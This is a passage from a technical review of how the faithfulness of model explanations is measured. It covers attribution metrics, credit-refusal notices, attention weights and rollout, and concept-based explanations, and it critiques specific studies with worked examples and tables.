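where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution from which the comparisons ω come, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation.

They rewrite eight metrics in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The eight fall into three groups, each based on a different assumption about what an explanation means.

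| Claim | Metrics |
|---|---|
| The attribution values predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The output depends on the features named | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| The features named support the output, or the others do not matter | Sufficiency, insertion score, PGU |

PGI and PGU add random noise to features and measure how much the output changes. A larger change is better for PGI, which perturbs the highest-ranked features, while a smaller change is better for PGU, which perturbs the rest.

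Two metrics can differ in three choices, which are their comparisons, their assessment and their aggregation. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both assess the drop in output and differ only in their comparisons. PGI counts a rise in output as much as a fall, while only a fall raises comprehensiveness. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation also differ in their aggregation, since infidelity uses an average and faithfulness correlation uses a correlation.

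Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because researchers share a general idea of faithfulness that leaves some choices open, and they fill in those choices differently. All eight metrics test an explanation against the model's outputs, but they rest on different interpretations of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues also consider two other possible reasons. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do with fairness, or they might agree on exactly what to measure and differ only in how well they measure it.

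A list of important words can't be judged faithful or unfaithful until someone decides what it claims. If an explanation lists "never" and "superb", it could mean that the prediction depends on those words, that they are enough to produce it, or simply that they have the largest attributions. The purpose of the explanation has to settle which claim is meant, so when two scores conflict, the right question is which claim the explanation's reader will rely on.

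### Reasons for refusing credit

They test this on the notices that US creditors must send when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered, and the creditor may not leave out a principal reason. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications and correct errors.

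Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would.

The rules support some of the choices in this procedure. A notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with an applicant it would approve. One example method in the official interpretation uses applicants at or just above the passing score, which favours a reference close to the cut-off. The bank's researchers instead illustrated their method with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

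Interactions between features are harder to handle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score (measured in log-odds), but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the high credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named. If the high credit use were a mistake in the applicant's file, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

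The standard metrics disagree about this notice too. The table compares three possible notices, with removed factors set to the approved reference.

| Reasons named | Total Shapley share | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | **4.0** |
| High credit use, missed payments | 5.0 | **7.0** | 6.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

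The notice that ranks highest on comprehensiveness is the one that would help the applicant most, since correcting the two factors it names lowers the score by 7. Sufficiency and the Shapley shares both rank the same notice highest. Helping applicants improve is one of the law's purposes, which is a reason to use comprehensiveness here. It doesn't work in general, though, because naming one of two faults still adds nothing to a notice's comprehensiveness when either fault alone would trigger the penalty.

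Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the cut-off but does not determine how to treat interactions. They leave the assessment and the aggregation to future work. Even in a case with detailed rules and a stated purpose, their approach narrows the choice of metric but does not settle it. A creditor could abuse this by calculating several scores and then adopting whichever claim suits its preferred notice. Stating and defending the claim before seeing any scores would prevent that.

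### Disagreement that is still error

The account also rules out measurement error less firmly than it seems to. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics cannot be imperfect measurements of one quantity, because each rewritten version reproduces its original exactly and the versions define different quantities. But metrics with different formulas can still be intended to measure the same thing. A thermometer in the sun and one in the shade each measure the temperature of their own bulb exactly, yet someone who wants to know the air temperature would still call the reading in the sun wrong.

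Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only metrics that use the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so they were bound to find that the metrics share a standard. It leaves out tests of whether an explanation matches the network's internal computation, which is a rival idea of faithfulness. It also leaves out ROAR, because ROAR changes the model. They acknowledge these limits, and they accept that some choices, such as what to put in place of removed features, may be part of the claim in one setting and a source of error in another.

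Some of the disagreement in the earlier studies looks like error. In LATEC, occlusion ranked third by region perturbation and sixteenth by pixel flipping, although both metrics test whether the output depends on the highest-ranked parts of the image. For ImageNet photographs, region perturbation replaced ten squares of 14 × 14 pixels, about 4% of the image, with random values, while pixel flipping blackened 224 pixels at a time. Readers are unlikely to interpret a heat map as describing the effect of one of these changes but not the other.

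LATEC also includes a metric called sufficiency, which is unrelated to ERASER's. It checks whether images with similar heat maps have the same predicted label. Klein and colleagues note that a sample of 50 or 100 images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes will almost never contain five or ten with the same label. With so few images sharing a label, the metric's ranking on ImageNet may be mostly noise.

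An auditor could separate the two kinds of disagreement by fixing the claim and varying only what it leaves unspecified. For a credit notice, the claim might be that correcting the two factors named would lower the risk score more than correcting any other two. The auditor could then repeat the comparison with many different narrowly approved applicants. If the same notice came first almost every time, a contrary result from sufficiency would be no reason to doubt it, because sufficiency tests a different claim. If the order kept changing from applicant to applicant, the score would be too unstable to choose between the notices, even though the auditor had picked the right metric.

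## Ranking attention weights against attribution scores

Attention weights are harder to interpret than attribution scores. The designer of an attribution method can say what its scores are supposed to mean, but a network computes attention weights to produce its output, and people interpret them as measures of importance afterwards. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, mainly ones that combine inputs such as images and text. They found that attention-based techniques were the most common kind of explanation and that few studies evaluated their explanations systematically.

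Attention weights rank the words of a text, just as attribution scores do, so a removal test can compare the two. In ERASER, attention hardly beat a random ranking on most datasets. This could mean that attention highlights words the model did not use, or that the weights don't correspond to individual words at all.

### From positions back to words

In the simplest models with attention, an encoder turns a text of T words into T vectors h₁ to h_T, called hidden states. The attention layer gives each one a weight αₜ, which is never negative, and the weights add up to 1. The classifier then receives the weighted sum

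h_α = Σₜ αₜhₜ.

The attention weight αₜ applies to the hidden state hₜ, and most encoders mix information from the surrounding words into hₜ. In "never dull", the hidden state at "dull" may include the negation. The model can then put almost all its weight on "dull" and still rely on "never".

In the extreme case, the encoder mixes the words so thoroughly that every hidden state is the same vector h. The weighted sum is then h whatever the weights are, so the weights have no effect on the output.

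A transformer mixes the words again in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. For each layer, it averages the weights over the attention heads (parallel sets of weights) to get a matrix W, and computes

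A = ½W + ½I.

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to its new one. Multiplying the layers' matrices, from last to first, gives each input word's share in each final position.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "never dull" and classifies it from a third, summary position. In the first layer, "dull" puts 0.9 of its attention on "never" and 0.1 on itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the summary position puts 0.8 on "dull" and 0.2 on "never". The last layer's weights make "dull" look four times as important as "never". Rollout reverses the order, giving "dull" 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and "never" 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.28. The remaining 0.5 stays with the summary position.

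Abnar and Zuidema ranked words by the last layer's raw attention weights and by attention rollout, then compared both rankings with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown word" token. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the rankings with gradients instead, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13.

Rollout is still an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the hidden states change. Rollout also ignores the output, as *AtMan* (2023) points out, so by default it gives the same ranking for every class. In most generative language models, each position can attend only to earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the text unless researchers correct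 for it.

Gradient-weighted attention accounts for the model's output by multiplying each attention weight αₜ by the rate at which the class score s changes with that weight, αₜ × ∂s/∂αₜ. A large weight on a vector that hardly affects the class score therefore gets a low attribution score.

These variants can give very different rankings. On language models, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that rollout was almost uncorrelated with the average or maximum attention weight (r² of at most 0.054). A removal score for "attention" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which variant they tested.

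### The debate of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. The paper tested both claims on recurrent networks for text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

For the first test, they computed Kendall's rank correlation between attention weights and two other rankings, one from gradients and one from leaving out one word at a time. They also tried an encoder that processes each word separately, which keeps information from mixing between words. The table gives the average correlations for the class that each dataset labels 0.

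| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The correlations are much higher when the encoder does not mix information between words, which supports the view that the encoder causes the low correlations. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they acknowledge that irrelevant words add noise to a rank correlation. But on nearly every dataset, those two measures agreed with each other more closely than either did with attention, and noise alone would not explain that difference.

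For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely affected the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste", but moving it to "was" gave practically the same prediction. The main exception was records that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words are decisive in those records, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

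Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected this second test. They argued that a trained model computes its weights from the text, and nothing shows that it would ever produce the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace also searched for substitutes separately for each text, so for an average IMDB review of 179 words, they could adjust 179 weights to match one output. Finally, finding another explanation does not make the original one false.

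They also retrained the models with equal attention weights on every position to test whether the models needed attention. On the diabetes records, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On 20 Newsgroups it fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so they dropped that dataset as a poor test case. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations were also on that dataset.

To find alternatives that a real model would produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole new models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. The training minimised

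difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention,

where λ sets how strongly the training rewards unusual attention. The adversaries succeeded. On IMDB, one had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, on a scale (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) that runs from 0 to 0.69. For the same change in predictions, though, the weights from Jain and Wallace's separate searches were much further from the original.

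These adversaries are better evidence than the detached weights, but they don't prove that attention is unfaithful. That conclusion assumes that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. An adversary may process the text differently, and then its attention should differ too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and sentence inference but could not make their attention differ.

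Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test used the weights to guide a simple network that sees each word without its context. On IMDB, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful about the words. It probably does, but the test, like ROAR, trains a new model, so it shows that the weights help to predict the label but not that the original model relied on the highlighted words. The original weights may even encode information about the label, since the model computed them after reading the whole text.

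### Removing a weight and removing a word

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, left the text unchanged but set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. This is a less demanding test because it checks only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the final classification, not which words do.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first tests networks that attend to the sentences of a document. Removing the highest attention weight left the decision unchanged in roughly 86% to 91% of documents, depending on the dataset. The paper compares this with removing a randomly chosen weight instead. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the highest weight. So the weights carry some information about what affects the decision, but the highest one seldom determines it.

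They then removed weights in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradient, ∂s/∂αₜ, often needed fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks that attend directly to words, the decision often did not change until most of the weights had been removed. It changed much sooner when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and even sooner with no encoder, where attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

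Attention rankings can therefore score worse than gradient-based rankings even when the test removes attention weights. One reason is that the effect of removing a weight depends on both the weight's size and the vector it multiplies, and the gradient reflects that vector.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* adds a test between the two kinds of removal. The test erases the content of words but keeps the attention weights from the original text, and compares this with letting the model recompute the weights. Each intervention supports different conclusions.

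| What the experimenter does | What a change in output shows |
|---|---|
| Deletes a word and reruns the model | The output depends on the word by some route |
| Erases a word's content but keeps the original attention weights | The output depends on that content when attention cannot adjust |
| Sets one weight in the last attention layer to zero | The output depends on the vector at that position, whichever words it draws on |
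| Moves the weights to other positions | The output depends on how that layer divides its attention |

In the phrase "never dull", setting the attention weight on "never" to zero may not change the model's output, because the hidden state at "dull" already includes the negation. Deleting "never" from the text, however, reverses the meaning. A near-zero weight on "never" would then accurately indicate the effect of zeroing the weight, but not the effect of deleting the word.

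Whether deletion is a fair test of attention weights depends on how people use them. Someone who sees "dull" highlighted in a review will assume the model relied on that word, and deleting it is a fair way to test that assumption. The deletion score is irrelevant to an engineer who wants to know which positions a layer draws information from.

### Words that count against the prediction

Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the predicted label. In the film review that calls the plot thin but the acting superb, suppose the largest weight is on "thin", and deleting that word raises the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.97. The weight correctly marks "thin" as a word the model used, but comprehensiveness is −0.03. A reader who saw only the weight would wrongly conclude that "thin" was a reason for the positive label.

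An attribution method with signed scores can rank "thin" last because the word counts against the prediction. This is a big advantage on any metric that rewards a fall in output. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, using signs more than doubled the score of integrated gradients on SST-2. Attention weights have no sign, so it is fairer to compare them with absolute attribution scores.

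Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned the sign problem into a metric. They take the feature x* with the largest explanation weight w, ignoring signs, remove it, and count a violation if

w(x*) × [s(x) − s(x∖x*)] < 0.

A violation means that a feature marked as supporting the output actually lowered it, or the reverse. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and for three versions that use the gradient of the output with respect to the weight. VQA 2.0 consists of questions about photographs.

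| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the missing sign, but their figures suggest it is only part of the problem. Multiplying by the sign alone leaves the top feature unchanged, so the improvement in that row comes entirely from labelling it correctly. Multiplying by the size alone still gives no negative scores, yet it reduces violations at least as much, which can only come from choosing a different top feature.

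The older metrics largely did not detect this. On two models that answer questions about images, raw attention had a violation rate of about 40% but scored as well as or better than gradient-weighted attention on sufficiency. Sufficiency covers many features at once, so one top-ranked feature with the wrong sign has little effect on the score.

The violation test treats a rise of 0.001 in the output the same as a rise of 0.5. If the top feature hardly mattered, the direction of the change would be close to random and violations would approach 50%, so a rate of 40% may partly reflect irrelevant features. The test also favours gradient-weighted attention, because one of the three removal methods that Liu and colleagues average over sets a feature's attention weights to zero. Zeroing a single weight lowers the output by roughly αₜ × ∂s/∂αₜ, which is what gradient-weighted attention computes.

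### Language models and vision transformers in 2026

Neither attention nor the gradient consistently scores better in recent results on language models. In *ICE* (2026), the gradient had a win rate of 73.4% and attention 59.6% for LFM2 on French text, but attention was slightly ahead for Qwen on German text, at 82.7% to 80.4%. In the Grad-ELLM comparison, neither always beat random scores, but the attention scores came only from the last layer, where a weight on a position is least likely to be a weight on the word at that position. A comparison that included rollout would be more informative.

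*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested explanations of image classifiers that detect defects in silicon wafer maps. Rollout on a vision transformer had the best insertion score and a deletion score of 0.211, far better than the 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM on three other networks.

This does not show that attention is more faithful than Grad-CAM, because each explanation came from a different network. Grad-CAM was also a weak baseline, since on one network it highlighted almost the same corner of every wafer. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's deletion score in a single training run rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on a ResNet had the best score, 0.559. They suggest that blurring a small defect leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise, which would penalise a map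 that locates the defect precisely.

They also ran RISE on the same vision transformers, which allows a direct comparison. The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of manufactured objects.

| Images | Deletion, rollout | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, rollout | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maps | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.689 | 0.818 |
| MVTec AD | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

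RISE did better than rollout in three of the four comparisons, all except insertion on MVTec AD. As usual, RISE has an advantage because it resembles the test. On MVTec AD, rollout's maps also overlapped most with the defects that people had marked, but its deletion score was the worst of the four networks' standard explanations. Attention in ERASER likewise agreed well with people but scored poorly on removal.

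Rollout needs one run of the model per image, while RISE needed 4,000. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest using rollout when an operator needs a heat map immediately and RISE as a slower check afterwards.

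## Ranking concept explanations against attribution scores

An experimenter can test attention weights and attribution scores by removing words or pixels. A concept explanation ranks directions in a hidden layer that stand for concepts such as "praise for the actors" or "striped", so the experimenter has to remove those directions inside the model.

### Concept deletion and insertion

The test adapts the deletion and insertion curves to a hidden layer:

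1. Choose a hidden layer. The part of the model before it turns the input into activations h, and the part after it, f, turns h into the output.
2. Find K concept directions v₁ to v_K in that layer and write the activations as amounts of each, h ≈ u₁v₁ + … + u_Kv_K.
3. Order the concepts by their importance to the predicted class.
4. Set the top concept's amount to zero, rebuild the activations, run f and record the class's logit. Continue down the list until no concepts remain.
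5. For insertion, start with all the amounts at zero and restore the concepts in the same order.

Jourdan and colleagues ran both tests on a RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews, using ten sets of 10,000 reviews. COCKATIEL's order beat a random order on both curves, and the reversed order did much worse. COCKATIEL ranks concepts by varying their amounts, so it has the same advantage in this test as RISE has in pixel deletion. The test also runs on activations rebuilt from the concepts, so their order could beat a random one even if the concepts missed half of what the model uses.

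*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds the concepts into an image classifier by inserting a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. The later layers receive only this rewritten version and are designed so that each logit can be split exactly into a sum of concept contributions. This lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%.

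They deleted concepts in order of contribution and compared this with deleting them in the orders given by gradients and by Sobol indices, the measure that COCKATIEL uses. Over 400 images, deleting by contribution produced the steepest fall in both logit and accuracy, especially in earlier layers. However, the Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because they were computed with 4 rounds of sampling instead of the usual 32. With so many concepts, even this reduced version took more than 32,000 model runs per image.

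In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions. The concepts responsible were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average activation. Removing an average could disrupt almost any prediction, so the drop in accuracy does little to explain any particular one. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the collapse disappeared, but ranking concepts by contribution still gave the best deletion order.

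*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose the concepts, whereas an algorithm finds them in both of these methods. The user supplies example pictures of, say, stripes, and the concept's direction is the difference between the average activations of these pictures and of random ones. The deletion test removes one concept in ten steps and leaves the others in place. It removes only the amount above the average for random pictures, so the concept falls to a typical level instead of zero.

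The table gives average scores for the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked first, second and third for a class.

| Network | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 14.23 / 18.37 / 18.87 | 4.23 / 0.49 / 0.02 |
| InceptionV3 | 11.00 / 12.10 / 12.96 | 2.16 / 1.12 / 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 9.68 / 10.32 / 10.75 | 1.50 / 0.91 / 0.46 |

These scores are areas under logit curves, so they can exceed 1 and can be compared only within the same network. On average, concepts ranked higher had larger effects. The insertion column adds little evidence because the insertion path is the deletion path in reverse. Each insertion score is the deletion score minus the logit that remains after the concept is removed.

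### Why these scores don't compare with word or pixel scores

Removing one concept out of ten is not comparable to removing 10% of the words, because the researcher chooses the number of concepts. Suppose a model's score of 1.0 comes from two concepts that contribute 0.8 and 0.2. Removing the larger one first gives a deletion curve that passes through 1.0, 0.2 and 0, with an area of 0.35. If another method splits the larger concept into four parts of 0.2 each, all five concepts contribute equally and the area is 0.50. A lower area counts as better, so the first explanation looks much better even though the model is the same and both explanations are correct.

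In practice, the differences are larger than this. *FaCT* has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts per layer, while COCKATIEL uses 10 or 20 in its experiments on beer reviews. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore compare importance measures only on the same concepts in the same layer. Matching word counts helps with explanations made of words and phrases, but not here, because a concept has no fixed number of words.

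Where the removal happens also matters. Deleting "never" from the input "never dull" affects every layer, while removing a concept from the last hidden layer affects only the final step, after the model has already combined the two words. Deleting the word therefore also tests how the model reads the phrase, while removing the concept tests only what the model does with the result.

Concepts also overlap. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define removal as the smallest change to the activations that brings a concept's reading to zero. If the reading is vᵀh, the new activations are

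h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v.

Suppose "car" and "wheel" have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a photograph has readings of 3 for "car" and 2 for "wheel". Removing "car" also lowers "wheel" to 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. Removing "wheel" next lowers "car" from 0 to −0.25. Because removing either concept changes the reading for the other, the measured effect of each depends on the order of removal. Even if the directions are perpendicular, removing "wheel" while keeping "car" may produce activations unlike those of any real photograph. For similar reasons, De Santis and colleagues warn against adding up the attributions of related concepts.

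Li and colleagues scored a concept by how much the model's output changed when they removed the concept or increased it by a tiny amount. They combined these two interventions with several ways of measuring the change, which gave seven metrics, and tested them on concepts from Pythia-70M, a small language model. One metric was too inconsistent between subsets of the data to be reliable. The other six correlated with each other at about 0.5 on average, so concept metrics disagree with each other much as attribution metrics do.

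The metrics also reward concepts with large effects. A concept trained to detect harmful questions scored higher than the average sparse-autoencoder concept, which scored higher than the average single neuron. These scores may show which concepts are influential, but the metrics would not reward an explanation for correctly calling a concept unimportant.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

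Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion scores for concepts altogether, because nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others and because the altered activations may be out of distribution. They also found that each new concept method came with its own test. Some researchers painted over pixels or filled them in, while others set weights or concept amounts to zero, and nobody had compared these tests.

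They propose checking whether a person could work out the model's output from the explanation. This requires a surrogate, a rule that turns the explanation into a predicted output. In their test, SURF, the surrogate for class i is a weighted sum,

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖuₖ,

where uₖ is the amount of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its stated importance for class i. SURF then compares the predicted logits with the real ones over all classes. It also converts both to probabilities and computes half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1. For example, if the model gives dog, wolf and fox probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2.

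An older test of this kind is the completeness score, which Yeh and other researchers introduced in 2020 with a concept method called ConceptSHAP. It trains a small network to rebuild the hidden activations from the concept amounts, passes them to the rest of the model and computes

Completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

If chance accuracy is 0.1, the model's accuracy is 0.9 and the accuracy from the concepts is 0.7, completeness is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The score shows whether the concepts *together* hold enough information to classify the images. It doesn't depend on the importance assigned to each concept, so an explanation could rank the concepts in the wrong order and still get the same score.

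Kumar and Ahuja compared the surrogates on an image classifier, using deliberately degraded explanations. The perfect explanation is the final layer's weights. The table shows how often each surrogate predicted the same class as the model. ICE, another concept method, reconstructs the activations without training an extra network.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP surrogate | ICE surrogate | SURF | SURF probability error |
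|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Only SURF's score gets worse at each step. ICE's surrogate scores the same when the importances are random, and ConceptSHAP's surrogate scores far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. The check favours SURF, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's weighted sum, but a test that scores random concepts above the model's own weights is clearly unreliable.

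They then applied SURF to seven concept methods, each with five concepts per class, on the same classifier.

| Method | Average logit error | Probability error | Same class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
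| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT, the image method that COCKATIEL adapts to text, has a probability error hardly better than the random explanation's 0.883.

That verdict is too harsh on CRAFT, whose surrogate predicts the model's class 90.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which measure shares of the variation in the output, so they need not be the right weights for a sum of logits. If the predicted logits are all much too small, the surrogate will give the 101 classes nearly equal probabilities. For a model that is 89% confident in its prediction, this alone would produce an error of about 0.88. SURF therefore tests the importances as additive weights, which is not how CRAFT defines them, although a reader who adds them up would be misled in this way.

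As Kumar and Ahuja point out, most of the methods also find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so their predictions for other images are poor. This matters more for explaining why the model chose "dog" over "wolf" than for explaining only what counted towards "dog".

SURF can still reveal differences that deletion misses. A deletion test had favoured HU-MCD over MCD, but under SURF, HU-MCD was more faithful when both methods used only a few concepts and MCD when they used many.

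SURF's main limitation is that it works only on the final layer, where the model computes a weighted sum. An explanation could get a perfect score by copying that layer's weights, even if nobody could interpret the resulting directions and the explanation gave no information about the earlier layers.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from the concept scores. If the last step is a weighted sum, setting score cₖ to zero changes the logit by exactly wₖcₖ, where wₖ is the concept's weight. Ranking concepts by wₖcₖ therefore gives the best possible deletion curve for the logit, whatever the concepts are. The deletion test does not check whether the score labelled "striped" is related to stripes.

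The score may also carry other information, a problem known as leakage. The final classifier might use small differences between high "striped" scores to distinguish zebras from tigers. The explanation would then attribute the distinction to stripes, even though the classifier based it on other information. Yu and colleagues' extractor had a similar fault, since it passed on the label through its choice of words.

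Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied concept bottlenecks added to a trained network. The network stays fixed while one component is trained to turn its activations into concept scores and another to predict the class from those scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they replaced the concept directions with random ones. Accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

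A classifier can be accurate even when its concept scores are meaningless. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless scores are c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂. A classifier can recover the original activation exactly, because a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7. Calling the scores "striped" and "yellow" would not affect its accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that m random scores are enough when activations vary in only m independent directions. This may also help explain why ConceptSHAP's surrogate did so well with random concepts.

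To check the concepts directly, they used artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures. They compared the trained final classifier with the correct rule for deriving the class from the true concepts. With 36 classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.03.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
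|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visually different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images labelled by CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

CLIP and Grounding DINO are models that link images to text. The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule is barely better than guessing, even though 85% of the concept judgements are right. Grounding DINO was poor at detecting these concepts. Most of them are absent from any one image, so a bottleneck that seldom marks a concept as present will still be right most of the time.

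Random labelling errors did little harm because they largely cancelled out in training. Systematic errors are worse, such as when a labelling model marks a boat in every image that contains water. When concepts are learned from a separate dataset, one warning sign of concept errors is that a simple classifier can easily distinguish that dataset from the task's images. On the artificial images, how easily the classifier could do this had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept errors, and measuring it requires no concept labels for the task.

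Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful if its scores match the concepts present. This differs from asking what the model used. They note that a bottleneck can fail their test without leakage, or pass it and still leak. In the Grounding DINO case, the classifier did use the scores, so a report of their contributions would be numerically correct but would give them the wrong names.

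*FaCT* avoids part of this problem because its concepts have no names until someone supplies them. Deletion does not test the naming step either. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic naming method, it named a concept they had interpreted as limbs "flexible".

### Candidates for a common test

One way to put concepts and words on the same scale is to normalise each deletion score by the scores of the best and worst possible orders, as Edin and colleagues do for attribution methods. The two correct explanations of the additive model score 0.35 and 0.50, and normalising would remove this difference only if it could handle ties. The five equal concepts give the same curve in any order, so their best and worst scores are equal and the normalised score is undefined. Normalised scores also measure only how well a method orders its concepts, so a set that missed most of what the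 model uses could still get a perfect score.

The surrogate test has the opposite problem. Integrated gradients and Shapley values already add up to the output minus a reference value, so a surrogate that adds them up is always accurate. It would be just as accurate if all the credit went to the wrong word, so the test is uninformative for these attribution methods. It is demanding for concept methods because they have to use the same importances for many images.

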